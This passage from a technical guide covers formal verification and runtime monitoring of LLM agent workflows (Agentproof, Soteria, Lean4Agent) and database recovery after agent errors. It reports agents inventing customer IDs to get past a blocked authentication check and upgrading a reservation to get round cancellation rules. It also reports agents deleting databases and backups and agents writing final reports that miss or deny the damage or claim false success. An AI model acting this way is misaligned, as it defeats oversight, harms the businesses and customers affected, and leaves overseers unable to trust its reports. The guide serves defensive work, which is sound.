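A program can test all three requirements at once by checking an equivalent condition, given in *Deciding Reachability and the Covering Problem with Diagnostics* (2026). When a step is added from the end back to the start, the resulting net must be live, meaning that every step can always happen again later, and bounded, meaning that the number of tokens can't grow without limit.

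People make these mistakes often. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite a study that found errors in over 10% of more than 2,000 process models. More than 20% of 604 reference models from the software company SAP had errors. Many of the SAP errors came from splitting a process in one way and joining it in another, as in the first mistake in the table. Another model treated a job application and the vacant position as the same thing, so it got stuck whenever a position had several applicants.

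Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022) proved in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* that deciding soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the net. With cancellation, one step can clear the tokens from other places, as when a customer withdraws a request and the shop drops all the open steps. No algorithm can decide soundness for every net of this kind. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) settled the last open case of this result. But van der Aalst showed that the check takes only polynomial time for most workflows that companies use, and the refund net has only five steps.

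### Why a sound workflow can pay the wrong refund

Van der Aalst and colleagues write that soundness covers errors that "can be detected without domain knowledge". The check is easy to apply because nobody has to specify the rules for refunds, but for the same reason it can't determine whether a refund is correct. The same tokens move through the net whether the agent returns $40 for the kettle or $120. A net can also be sound if the shop returns the money before asking for approval.

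Van der Aalst deliberately left the data out of the net because people and complicated programs make the decisions, and nobody can model their behaviour completely. In an insurance workflow, for example, the net includes the choice between accepting and rejecting a claim, but not the facts behind it. If a workflow is sound when every choice is free, it stays sound when data determine the choices, as long as no option is ignored forever. A language model is another such decision-maker, so a sound workflow won't get stuck whatever the model chooses, but the model may still choose wrongly.

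The method also follows each case in isolation, so it can't detect that two refund cases are for the same kettle.

### Agentproof

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library for defining an agent's steps and the allowed moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns these definitions from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK) into graphs. Each node has a type, such as a model call, a tool call, a human review or a router that picks the next step.

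A general model checker could find the same defects. This is a program that explores every state a system can reach and tests each one against a rule. But a developer would first have to translate the workflow into the checker's own language, which took about 60 lines for an email workflow with eight nodes. Agentproof does this automatically, then runs six checks on the structure:

- The agent can reach every exit from the entry.
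- Every node the agent can reach has a path to an exit.
- Every node except an exit has a next step.
- Every edge that leaves a router has a condition.
- The graph contains a human review.
- Every tool node names its tools.

Suppose a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Those emails stop at the draft, and no error appears. A test finds this only if it includes a normal-priority email, whereas Agentproof finds the dead end without running anything and prints the path to it.

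The first three checks resemble soundness but are weaker, because a graph without tokens can't show that a step is waiting for two branches. Agentproof's checks would accept the faulty refund net, where a rejected case waits forever for the kettle, because the graph still has a path from "Reject" through "Close the case" to the end.

The basic check for human review is weak because a person who corrects the wording of the email would satisfy it, even if nobody approved the refund. A stricter, optional version removes all human steps from the graph and looks for a path to a sensitive tool. If there is one, the agent can use that tool without human review. A shop should use this version for its payment tool.

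Agentproof also checks rules about the order of steps. It turns each rule into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. For "never call `drop_table`", the automaton has two states, safe and violated. For "a human review must follow an email draft", it also has a waiting state. Agentproof then explores every reachable combination of a graph node and an automaton state. If none includes "violated", no path through the graph can break the rule. The search also follows paths that the agent would never take, so it can raise false alarms.

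The formal definition of that second rule misses a case. The automaton enters its violated state only when the agent drafts a second email before anyone has reviewed the first, so a workflow that drafts one email and ends without a review does not break the rule. However, Xavier and colleagues report that their tool flagged a missing review of this kind.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, deliberately including typical mistakes. Five had structural defects and ten had no human review, though the team considered some of those ten too harmless to need one. The results show that the tool can find such defects, but the team states that they don't indicate how common the defects are in real systems.

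The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes, so speed isn't a problem. Recognising what each node does is harder. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human review by the word "human" in the node's name, so it would treat a node called `manager_approval` as a model call. If the program changes its graph while running, the earlier result no longer applies.

The bigger limitation is that many agents have no informative graph. If an agent freely picks its tools in a loop, its graph has one node for the model, one for the tools, and an edge from the tools back to the model. That graph can pass the structural checks whether the agent issues a refund or deletes the orders table.

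### How Soteria describes rules and plans

For agents like this, the model has to write the plan after reading the request. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write such a plan in a restricted language, proves properties of it, and then monitors each tool call as the agent carries it out.

The system first needs specifications. A language model drafts them from the company's policy documents and the descriptions of its tools, and people correct the draft. All later tasks in the same business can then use them. A tool contract covers a single call. It has a precondition on the inputs, such as a positive amount for a payment, and a postcondition on the result, such as a confirmation number. Policy specifications cover the whole sequence of calls. One of the airline examples says that the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already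 flown any part of it:

```text
For every call c to Cancel-Resv
there is a call c' to No-Flown such that
    c' comes before c,
    c' and c have the same reservation ID, and
    c' returned true.
```

A specification can also restrict where a value comes from. For example, the amount of a refund must depend on the result of an earlier lookup of the same reservation. This would stop the shop's agent from inventing an amount, but not from refunding $120 for the kettle, since $120 is in the order it looked up.

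The plan itself is a guarded transition system. This is a graph of states in which each transition performs at most one action and may have a guard, a condition that must hold before the plan can take it. He and colleagues illustrate this with a flawed plan for cancelling a reservation, here under a simplified policy that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking:

| State | Action | Next state |
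|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel if the result is at most 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan looks sensible and handles both outcomes of the age check, but it never checks whether the passenger has already flown.

### Proving that the plan breaks a rule

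Soteria turns the plan into proof conditions, which are logical statements that must all be true if the plan is correct. It gives them to Dafny, a programming language with an automated verifier. For each state *s*, Soteria builds a formula Σ(*s*) that describes everything known about the plan's variables at that point. After the lookup, for instance, the formula includes what the lookup tool's contract guarantees about its result. Dafny must then prove three kinds of statement.

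1. Every tool call meets its precondition. If a transition has guard *g* and calls a tool with precondition *P*, then Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P* must hold.
2. The plan can't get stuck. Σ(*s*) must be possible, or the plan could never reach that state. At least one way out must also be open, so Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ must hold for the guards of the outgoing transitions.
3. Every path obeys the policy. For this, Soteria adds an imaginary log to the plan, with the order, inputs and result of each relevant call. It also tracks which tools' results went into each variable. Wherever the plan can end, each policy rule must be true of the log.

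The cancellation plan can't get stuck at "Check rules", because the number of hours is always either at most 24 or more than 24. But on the path to "Done", the log contains one cancellation and no flown-status check. The rule requires that check to have returned true before the cancellation, so Dafny can't prove that the plan follows the rule. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the model. The corrected plan checks the flown status between the lookup and the age check.

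The model gets up to eight retries. If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the one it could prove the most about and warns the agent about what it couldn't prove. To make plans more likely to pass, Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations. It has already verified each sub-plan, so a larger plan can use it like a tool with its own contract. In tests on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

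### Monitoring the calls

Even after a plan has been proved to follow the rules, the model may skip a step or improvise when carrying it out. Before each tool call, Soteria's monitor adds the proposed call to the record of what the agent has done and tests the updated record against the rules. If the agent tries to cancel the reservation without the flown-status check, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent can then run the check and try again. The monitor works with actual values and doesn't need Dafny, so it adds almost no delay.

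By default, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan as a flowchart but may depart from them. If a customer also asks about a second reservation, the agent can look it up because no rule forbids this. A strict mode, meant for high-stakes work, allows only the calls in the plan, so it would block the lookup.

The monitor is better at preventing a forbidden call than at ensuring a required one. In the shop, it could block the agent from sending the confirmation email before the refund. But if the agent issues the refund and then stops, there is no call to block, and the monitor can only report the missing email at the end. The plan check helps here because it rejects any plan that can finish without the email.

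### What the Soteria experiments found

He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 about airline reservations, 114 about retail orders, and 43 involving files, documents and a command line. They compared it with an unprotected agent and three systems that check each call as it comes up. With Soteria, the agent broke no rules in any test. The best result among the alternatives was 93% of tasks without a violation.

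The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, first with the best alternative and then with Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

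On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. The researchers counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforced, so the 100% conformance shows that the monitor works but not whether any rules were missing.

The success rates are more informative, since a system could avoid every violation by refusing to act, but they depend on how success is defined. If all completed tasks count, even those where the agent broke a rule, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 19% of the file and document tasks with Soteria and 30% without any protection.

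Opus's large gain in retail came mostly from getting the agent to act. Without Soteria, it often gathered everything it needed for an exchange and then handed the customer over to a person. It made the expected change in 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% when it had a plan. The alternatives received the written policy but not Soteria's library of procedures, so better instructions may explain part of the difference.

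It is also unclear how much the proof itself contributes. On the airline tasks, checking the plans raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44% to 46% and left Gemini 3 Flash's at 32%. The library raised these rates to 50% and 38%, and the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. He and colleagues didn't test their monitor with unchecked plans, so these results don't show what the proof adds to a monitor.

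The main results come from a single run of each task. In a separate test, the team ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the alternatives, 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria had none.

Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, so airline and retail tasks cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as with an unprotected agent. File and document tasks needed only one plan each and were cheaper than without protection, because the agent wasted fewer steps. A company with a narrow refund job could write and verify its plan once. For more varied work, these results suggest starting with a monitor and adding plan checks where a later step must happen or a half-finished task would be hard to repair.

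### Lean4Agent and the steps a model performs

Soteria's rules mostly concern tool calls, but in many workflow steps a model just reads something and reaches a conclusion. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes these steps in the proof, which is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

Lean4Agent has three layers. The first checks the structure, for example whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step has written. The second gives every step a precondition and a postcondition and proves that each step's precondition follows from what earlier steps have established. This proof assumes that if a step starts with its precondition satisfied, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition, an assumption called *LLMExec*.

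In the shop, one step might be "read the customer's message and work out the amount owed", with the postcondition that the amount equals the price of the returned item. The next step requires a correct amount, so the proof succeeds. If the model misreads the message and returns $120, the proof is still valid, but its assumption that the amount is correct was false for that refund. The proof shows only that the steps fit together if the model does each one correctly.

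The third layer therefore checks the assumption on actual runs. Lean can test precise conditions, such as whether a result has the required format, and ordinary programs test some others. Another language model judges the conditions that are stated only in words. Unless the warehouse had recorded the returned item, these would probably include "The amount matches what the customer returned," so the shop's most important check would again depend on a model.

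Wang and colleagues tested five models on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about research papers. Workflows that passed verification did 11.94% better on average than those that failed. A model wrote the candidate workflows, and a carefully written one may be more likely to pass the check and to work well. The result suggests that the check is useful for filtering out badly designed workflows. The experiment didn't measure how often *LLMExec* holds, and none of the tasks involved a live database.

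### Plans that take shape during execution

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what agents may do. They found a trade-off between giving guarantees for whole plans and scaling to open-ended plans assembled during execution, and none of the studies had a method that did both. Static checks such as Agentproof's can cover every path through a workflow, but only if the workflow is finite and exists in advance. Monitors can handle an agent that decides as it goes, but they can't examine steps it hasn't chosen yet.

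The systematic search ended on 29 May 2026, before Soteria appeared. Soteria partly closes this gap, since it verifies plans that a model has just written for a new request and writes another plan when the conversation changes. But the plans are still finite, can't contain loops and can use only tools with contracts. Even with the library, half of the airline plans had eight states or fewer. An agent that spends hours diagnosing a database can't write such a plan at the start because each query depends on the result of the last one.

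Longer plans are also hard to check. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions, and the number of states a model checker must explore grows exponentially with a plan's length. Translating a plan from ordinary language adds another source of error. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, GPT-5 was very accurate at judging whether plans followed rules, with an F1 score of 96.3% (a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms). The plans had been translated into state graphs for a model checker, but nobody had verified that the graphs meant the same as the original plans.

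The survey also gives evidence that a monitor alone may not be enough. In another study, a system blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they invented customer IDs to get past the authentication check and kept trying. That study used two fairly small open-weight models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its result as very low. Still, the results of Soteria and an earlier system, Agent-C, are consistent with the idea that agents do better when they have a permitted alternative. When a call would break the rules, Agent-C makes the model generate one that satisfies them. With GPT-5, this raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%.

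The survey is incomplete. One person selected the studies, and three of the researchers later checked the search and found ten relevant papers it had missed. But the trade-off doesn't depend on those papers, because no method can examine a step that doesn't exist yet.

### What a proof takes for granted

When Dafny accepts a plan, it has proved that every path through the plan satisfies the written rules, provided that the tools behave as their contracts describe. This proof protects the live data only if three further assumptions hold.

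The specifications have to be complete. In one airline test, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. An unprotected agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether the passenger had flown. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because the reservations ended up cancelled. He et al. write that the policy doesn't permit this workaround, and that Soteria would have blocked the cancellations until the agent had checked the flown status. However, their formal eligibility rule accepts any reservation whose cabin is "business", so an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and confirmed that the passenger hadn't flown would satisfy both cancellation rules.

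The tool contracts have to be accurate. If `cancel_order` also emails the customer and its contract doesn't mention this, a plan that was proved to send one email may send two. Soteria stops the task when a tool's result contradicts its contract, but by then the tool has already run. It also can't detect an effect that doesn't appear in the result.

Finally, the data must stay the same between a check and the action that relies on it. Suppose the agent confirms at 9:00 that a passenger hasn't flown, waits for the customer to reply, and cancels the reservation at 11:00. If the flight left at 10:00, the plan and the monitor both still allow the cancellation, because the 9:00 check is recorded as true. The refund agents that each found $0 already refunded had the same problem, so the shop should keep its refund limit in the database even if it also verifies plans.

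A rejection doesn't prove that a plan is dangerous, because Dafny may run out of time while checking a correct one. Soteria allows it ten seconds per state.

### Reviewing specifications that a model wrote

Most companies don't have the expertise to write formal rules, so they may have a language model write them. Those rules still need review, because a wrong rule usually looks like a correct one. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its answers had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are old and current ones would probably do much better, but a verifier still can't detect this kind of error. It checks the plan against the rule as written, so it may approve a harmful plan if the rule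 is wrong.

People make such errors too. One of Agentproof's example policies is meant to ensure that someone approves each software deployment, but its formal version requires an approval to follow a deployment, so the software may go live before anyone has approved it. In the shop, the same mistake would let the agent refund the money before asking the manager.

He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark on their specifications, 98 in total. They went through each policy clause by clause and confirmed that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one specification. They still found wrong and missing specifications when they audited the results, and had to correct them. A shop would face the same problem, but might first discover the errors in its accounts.

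The reviewer should therefore know the refund policy and see examples as well as formulas. For each rule, the team can write a few short records of tool calls, decide which ones the policy allows, and run the monitor on them. For the flown-status rule, one record might contain a check that returned true, a later check that returned false, and then a cancellation. The airline would want to block that cancellation, but the rule allows it because the first check returned true. The rule should instead require that the most recent check before the cancellation returned true.

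## Restoring data and workflow state after a mistake

If a harmful change gets past every check, the shop has to repair the damage, probably while customers are waiting. The order of work matters because a hasty step can destroy something that a later step needs:

1. Stop the agent.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Preserve the logs and the damaged data.
4. Compare the current state with a known good copy.
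5. Choose a restore point, then restore the data or repair the affected rows.
6. Reconcile the result with the payment provider, the warehouse and other outside systems.

### Stopping the agent and saving the evidence

The first two steps shouldn't wait for a diagnosis. An agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, as Abdelwahab points out, and may make things worse while trying to fix them. An engineer should stop the program that runs the agent and then cut off its database account:

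```sql
ALTER ROLE refund_agent NOLOGIN;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid) FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'refund_agent';
```

The first statement blocks new logins, and the second ends sessions already open. The shop should also cancel any other credential the agent could read and look for accounts the agent may have created. It should pause the programs that process the outbox and pack orders too, because they can send a payment or parcel based on a wrong row.

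Some databases have an undo feature that expires within minutes, so the team should check for one before starting a long investigation. The team then saves the agent's conversation and tool calls, the database server's log and the cloud provider's event log.

The team should also save the damaged data. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* recommends copying the whole data directory before replacing it with a backup. If there isn't enough space, the team should at least copy the folder with the latest part of the change log, since some of those changes may not have reached the backup storage yet.

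### Finding out what changed

An agent's own account is a poor guide for repairing the damage it caused. Kaya and colleagues compared agents' final reports with the actual changes in 739 trials where the agents had caused damage. In at least 149 of these trials (20%), the agent left no usable account. In 123 trials it wrote no report, nearly always because it ran out of turns. Of the 616 reports that agents did write, at least 26 missed or denied the change.

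The agents had only 15 turns each, so a higher limit might have produced more reports. But the share of unusable reports could be higher than measured, because an automatic check accepted any report that named the changed table, and nobody reread the accepted ones. For example, "I tidied up `orders`" would have passed, although it doesn't identify the rows or their old values.

The researchers therefore advise operators to compare the data itself. The team can restore a backup on a second server, copy its orders table into the live database as `restored_orders`, and run a query like this:

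```sql
SELECT r.id, r.deliver_by AS old_date, o.deliver_by AS new_date
FROM restored_orders r LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.id = r.id
WHERE o.id IS NULL OR o.deliver_by IS DISTINCT FROM r.deliver_by;
```

The result lists orders that have disappeared and orders with a different delivery date. To find rows that the agent added, the team runs the same comparison in the other direction. The list also includes legitimate changes made since the backup. If the agent has its own account and the server logs every statement, the team can tell which changes were the agent's.

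### Backups and the change log

A backup contains only the data that existed when it ran. Grigorev's last nightly backup at DataTalks.Club ran at 2 a.m. and the agent deleted the database at about 11 p.m., so the backup couldn't include anything students had submitted in the 21 hours between.

A change log can fill this gap. PostgreSQL records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log, mainly so it can recover after a crash. If the shop also saves this log, it can use point-in-time recovery, which restores the backup and replays the changes up to a chosen moment, such as one second before the deletion.

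| Situation | Latest usable state | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion at 11 p.m., with only a 2 a.m. backup | 2 a.m. | 21 hours |
| Deletion at 11 p.m., with the log also copied elsewhere every minute | Just before 11 p.m. | About a minute at most |
| Faulty update found three days later, with the same backup and log | Just before the update | Three days of valid work, unless the team repairs only the affected rows |

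The minute in the second row is lost only if the whole server disappears. If the agent drops one table but the server survives, the rest of the log is still there, so nothing from before the drop is lost.

PostgreSQL doesn't archive its write-ahead log by default. Once an administrator turns archiving on, the server saves the log in 16 MB files, each only when it is full. A database with few writes might take hours to fill a file, so the administrator should also set `archive_timeout`, which makes the server start a new file after a given time. A minute or so is reasonable, according to the PostgreSQL documentation. But a file closed early still takes up 16 MB, so a one-minute limit can produce about 23 GB a day before compression.

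The program that copies the files also needs monitoring. If it reports success without having saved a file, PostgreSQL may delete the original, and a later replay can't continue past the missing file. If it keeps failing, the unsaved files can fill the disk and stop the server.

Point-in-time recovery in PostgreSQL has two restrictions that often surprise people. It can't start from an export made with `pg_dump`, so a company that has only nightly exports can't recover to a chosen minute. It also restores everything on the database server, so to get one table back, the team has to restore to a second server and copy the table from there.

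A replica isn't a substitute for a backup, because it normally repeats the agent's deletion within seconds.

### Choosing the restore point

The team can specify the stopping point as a time or as a named marker in the log. The tool that runs the agent's approved batches could create a marker before each one, for example with `pg_create_restore_point('before batch 17')`, so that the team doesn't have to work out exactly when the damage began.

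Without a marker, it may take several attempts to find the right moment. PostgreSQL allows for this by giving each restored version of the database a new "timeline", so its log doesn't overwrite the original one. The PostgreSQL documentation gives the example of someone who drops an important table at 5:15 p.m. on Tuesday, notices at noon on Wednesday, and restores the database to 5:14 p.m. on Tuesday. If the team later needs something from Wednesday morning, it can still recover it from the old timeline. Ordinary users should stay locked out until someone has inspected the restored data, since any orders they place would be lost if the team had to restore again.

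### Damage found three days later

Suppose an agent gives 312 orders the wrong delivery date, 12 December, at 9 a.m. on Monday, and nobody notices until Thursday. Restoring the whole database to 8:59 a.m. on Monday would remove three days of orders, payments and refunds. The team can instead restore that state on a second server and copy back only the dates:

```sql
UPDATE orders o SET deliver_by = r.deliver_by
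FROM restored_orders r
WHERE o.id = r.id
  AND o.deliver_by = '2026-12-12'
  AND o.deliver_by IS DISTINCT FROM r.deliver_by;
```

The date condition skips any order that someone has already corrected, but a customer who chose 12 December on Tuesday would lose that choice. Like any other bulk change, this repair needs a dry run and a row limit. A count above 312 would reveal the problem.

A trigger can save the old row, the time and the account to a history table each time a row changes, so the team can restore exactly the 312 rows that the agent changed. The trigger should record `session_user` as the account, because inside a `SECURITY DEFINER` procedure `current_user` is the procedure's owner. The agent must not be able to change the history table. The table is lost if the database is lost, so the team still needs backups.

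Selective repair takes more thought than a full restore, and it corrects only the values the team looks for. Some parcels may already have left on the wrong day, and customers may have received notices with the wrong date. Selective repair is still usually better when the database has recorded valid changes since the mistake. A full restore is simpler when the whole database is gone or the mistake is only a few minutes old.

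Both methods need a backup from before the mistake. If the shop finds wrong refunds only when it checks its accounts at the end of the month, keeping a week of backups isn't enough.

### How well minimum backups worked

In one part of their study, Kaya and colleagues used scripted mistakes instead of live agents to test recovery on four relational databases. They ran each mistake first with no backup, then with the minimum backup that the vendor's documentation describes. This minimum was a full backup plus the change log for PostgreSQL, an export plus the binary log (their equivalent of the change log) for MySQL and MariaDB, and a copy of the database file for SQLite.

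| Database | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | With the minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | 0 |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | 0 |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | 0 |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | 0 |

The zeros show that the vendors' instructions work, but they don't measure how much data a business would lose. The researchers made each backup right after loading the data, and nobody placed an order between the backup and the mistake. In a real shop, restoring the SQLite copy would also discard everything written since the backup, because SQLite has no log to replay.

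One mistake outlasted the recovery on MySQL and MariaDB. A script had created a superuser, an account with unlimited rights, and the account remained because the export covered only the shop's databases. PostgreSQL's recovery removed it because the restore covers the whole server, including its accounts. A full copy of the MySQL or MariaDB server might also have removed it, but the study didn't test one. After restoring either of these systems, an operator should check the list of accounts separately, or an agent could still have access that nobody meant to give it.

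### What databases can undo without a backup

A few systems can reverse some mistakes without any preparation, but the four relational databases offer little such recovery. Their results differed on only one of the 21 scripted mistakes, a dropped table, which PostgreSQL and SQLite could roll back but MySQL and MariaDB could not.

The differences are larger among the other systems that Kaya and colleagues tested with live agents:

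| System | What it can undo by default | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | Dropping or emptying a table, from a snapshot it takes first | Updating or deleting rows |
| ClickHouse | Dropping a table, for 480 seconds | Emptying a table, or updating or deleting rows |
| Valkey | Emptying one database, if someone saves the last snapshot before the next one replaces it | Emptying all databases at once |
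| Kafka | None of the deletions tested | Deleting a topic |

Agents using the default account destroyed marked records in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra, and its snapshots undid all of these losses. Across both kinds of account, 82 of 83 losses were reversible. The exception came from an `UPDATE`, for which Cassandra takes no snapshot.

Recovery reduced the number of ClickHouse trials with losses from 68 to 17. ClickHouse, a database for analysis, keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, during which the command `UNDROP TABLE` brings it back, unless the statement that dropped it included the option `SYNC`. The researchers repeated the agents' statements and tried the recovery seconds later. An operator who noticed the mistake after ten minutes would have lost those tables. The researchers added the recovery test for both systems after the first results were in.

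These defaults are worth knowing in the first minutes of an incident, but none of them would help the shop with a wrong delivery date.

### Copies the agent cannot delete

A backup stored next to the live data can be lost along with it, or even before it. The copy of the orders table that the experimenters left beside the original accounted for 215 of the 392 losses under the default account. Of these, 154 followed the request to remove everything except a few named tables, and 61 followed the request to free disk space, where the copy was the easiest thing to drop. In 53 trials of the disk-space request, agents also destroyed marked records in the audit log, so a company shouldn't keep its only record of changes in the same database either.

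PocketOS had the same weakness in its storage. Railway kept the backups on the volume that the agent deleted, and Crane hadn't known this, according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

A copy of the data survives an agent's mistake if the agent's credentials can't reach it. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which survived because Claude had no access to it.

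For a database, the production server should be able to add files to the backup storage but not overwrite or delete them. A separate account should remove old backups, and its credentials should not be on any machine the agent can use. The agent shouldn't be able to read the backups either, because they contain almost everything in the database, including rows the agent's permissions hide.

Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, in storage that retains earlier versions of deleted files. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but concedes that someone can switch it off from the command line. An agent with full rights to the cloud account could also switch it off, so the safest backup is in a different account.

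### Soft deletes

A soft delete hides data for a set period before destroying it. Railway added a 48-hour soft delete to its API after the PocketOS deletion. Railway now also delays deleting backups, according to Abdelwahab.

Two days is enough time to notice a deletion that takes down a website, but it may not be enough for a database that few people use. If an agent deletes one at 6 p.m. on Friday, the deletion becomes final on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. An agent can also bypass the delay and destroy the data at once if it has permission to empty the trash or to add an option like ClickHouse's `SYNC`.

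The shop can do the same for single rows by adding a `deleted_at` column to the orders table. The agent has no permission to delete orders, but it can call a procedure that fills in this column. Every ordinary query has to skip the marked rows, and a program with its own account permanently deletes them after 30 days. Until then, one short `UPDATE` undoes a mistaken deletion.

Any query that doesn't exclude soft-deleted rows can introduce errors, such as a report that counts cancelled orders as sales. A soft delete doesn't preserve overwritten values, so the history table is still useful.

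### Testing the restore every night

Nobody knows whether a backup works until someone restores it. The nightly test that Grigorev set up on AWS has five steps:

1. At 2 a.m., AWS makes its regular automated backup.
2. At about 3 a.m., a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. A second program runs a simple query that counts the rows in one table.
4. If the query works, the program stops the new database but doesn't delete it, so Grigorev pays only for its storage.
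5. The previous night's copy is then deleted.

This tests the backup and leaves a recent copy that could take over if production fails. The copy may be almost a day old, though, so switching to it would lose the work done since 2 a.m.

Counting rows is also a weak test, because a table can have the right number of rows but the wrong contents. The shop could run the queries that list broken invariants, check that the newest order is from just before the backup, and record how long the restore took. About once a month, someone should also practise recovering to a chosen minute, which uses the saved log, unlike a nightly restore.

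A restored copy, like one made for testing migrations, must not be able to reach outside services. Otherwise, an outbox program that starts on it may send real payments and emails.

### Reconciling with payments, parcels and messages

Restoring the database doesn't change anything outside it. At 3 p.m., the agent refunded $40 for the returned kettle under approval 311. Suppose the shop then restores its only backup, taken at 2 a.m. that day, after a deletion at 11 p.m. The restored database shows the order as paid, with no refund or approval, but the customer already has the $40. If the agent handles the request again, the second refund stays within the $120 limit and goes through.

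After a restore, the outbox, scheduled jobs and agents should stay off while the team brings the records up to date. The payment provider's history is the best place to start. Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* explains how to list the events a shop has missed, beginning after the last one in its records. Its example lists only events that Stripe couldn't deliver. The team has to leave out this filter, because the shop received the day's events and then lost them in the restore.

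The list goes back only 30 days, so a team that restored a three-month-old backup, as PocketOS first did, would have to look up the older payments itself.

Processing these events with the shop's normal software can repeat work. If the list of processed events is in the database, the restore has also set that list back by 21 hours, so the software will treat the whole day's events as new and might email every customer again. Fintoc, a payment company, advises that fetching too many events does no harm if the software is idempotent, because it skips those it has already processed. That is true after an ordinary interruption, which leaves the list intact.

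The team needs to update the tables without repeating outside actions such as payments and emails. The outbox helps because new ones wait there as rows while the program that sends them is off. The team can compare each row with the outside records before turning the program on again.

| Outside record | Restored database | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The provider returned $40 | No refund | Record the approval and the refund, but don't pay again |
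| The provider received $95 | No order | Rebuild the order from the payment details and the confirmation email |
| The carrier collected a parcel | The order is still marked "paid" | Mark it as shipped, so the warehouse doesn't pack it again |
| The email service sent a confirmation | The email is waiting in the outbox | Mark the email as done |
| The provider has no record of a refund | The payment is waiting in the outbox | Check the approval, then send the payment with its original key |

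The constraints should stay on during repairs, since people make mistakes then too. They also determine the order of repairs. A refund has to match an approval, so the team must first recover approval 311 from a log or ask the manager to enter it again.

### When idempotency keys stop protecting

The team has to look up each waiting payment before restarting the outbox, because the provider may have already deleted the idempotency keys that would catch a repeated payment. Stripe may remove keys from the older version of its API once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a later request with the same key as new. The default in Checkout.com's *Idempotency* is also 24 hours, whereas Cash App stores successful responses for at least 30 days. If the shop restores a database three days after the mistake, an old outbox row could therefore cause a second payment through Stripe or Checkout.com.

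Keys can also block a legitimate refund. The shop builds its keys from sequential approval numbers. After the restore, the counter is back where it was at 2 a.m., so a new approval for a different customer may also get the number 311. Its refund then carries the key `pay-311`, which the provider has already seen. Stripe compares the two requests and returns an error if they differ, so the new customer doesn't get the money.

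Before reopening, the team should raise this counter above the highest number in any outside record. They should do the same for order numbers, because the warehouse may already have printed the lost ones on parcels.

The team then runs the invariant queries and checks that the day's refunds in the database add up to the provider's total. Customers can return once both checks pass. The team should reconnect the agent last, with new credentials and without the access that allowed it to cause the damage.

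Some of the lost work won't be recorded anywhere else. If a customer changed a delivery address, the payment provider and the warehouse may both have no record of the change, in which case the shop will have to ask the customer.

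## Testing the agent and its safeguards before granting production access

A company with constraints, narrow permissions, previews and backups still doesn't know how often its agent will make mistakes that require them. It can find out by testing the agent on a copy of its systems, as long as it scores the resulting data rather than the agent's report. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) ran models on 507 simulated business workflows and found that an agent may update the wrong record or set the wrong status while reporting success.

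### Comparing the data before and after

State-based scoring saves the state of the data, lets the agent work, and compares the result with what a correct run would produce. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (Roy and Hölzel, 2026) sorts the changed rows into three groups. Matched rows appear in both the correct run and the agent's run, missing rows only in the correct run, and extra rows only in the agent's. The score is matched / (matched + missing + extra).

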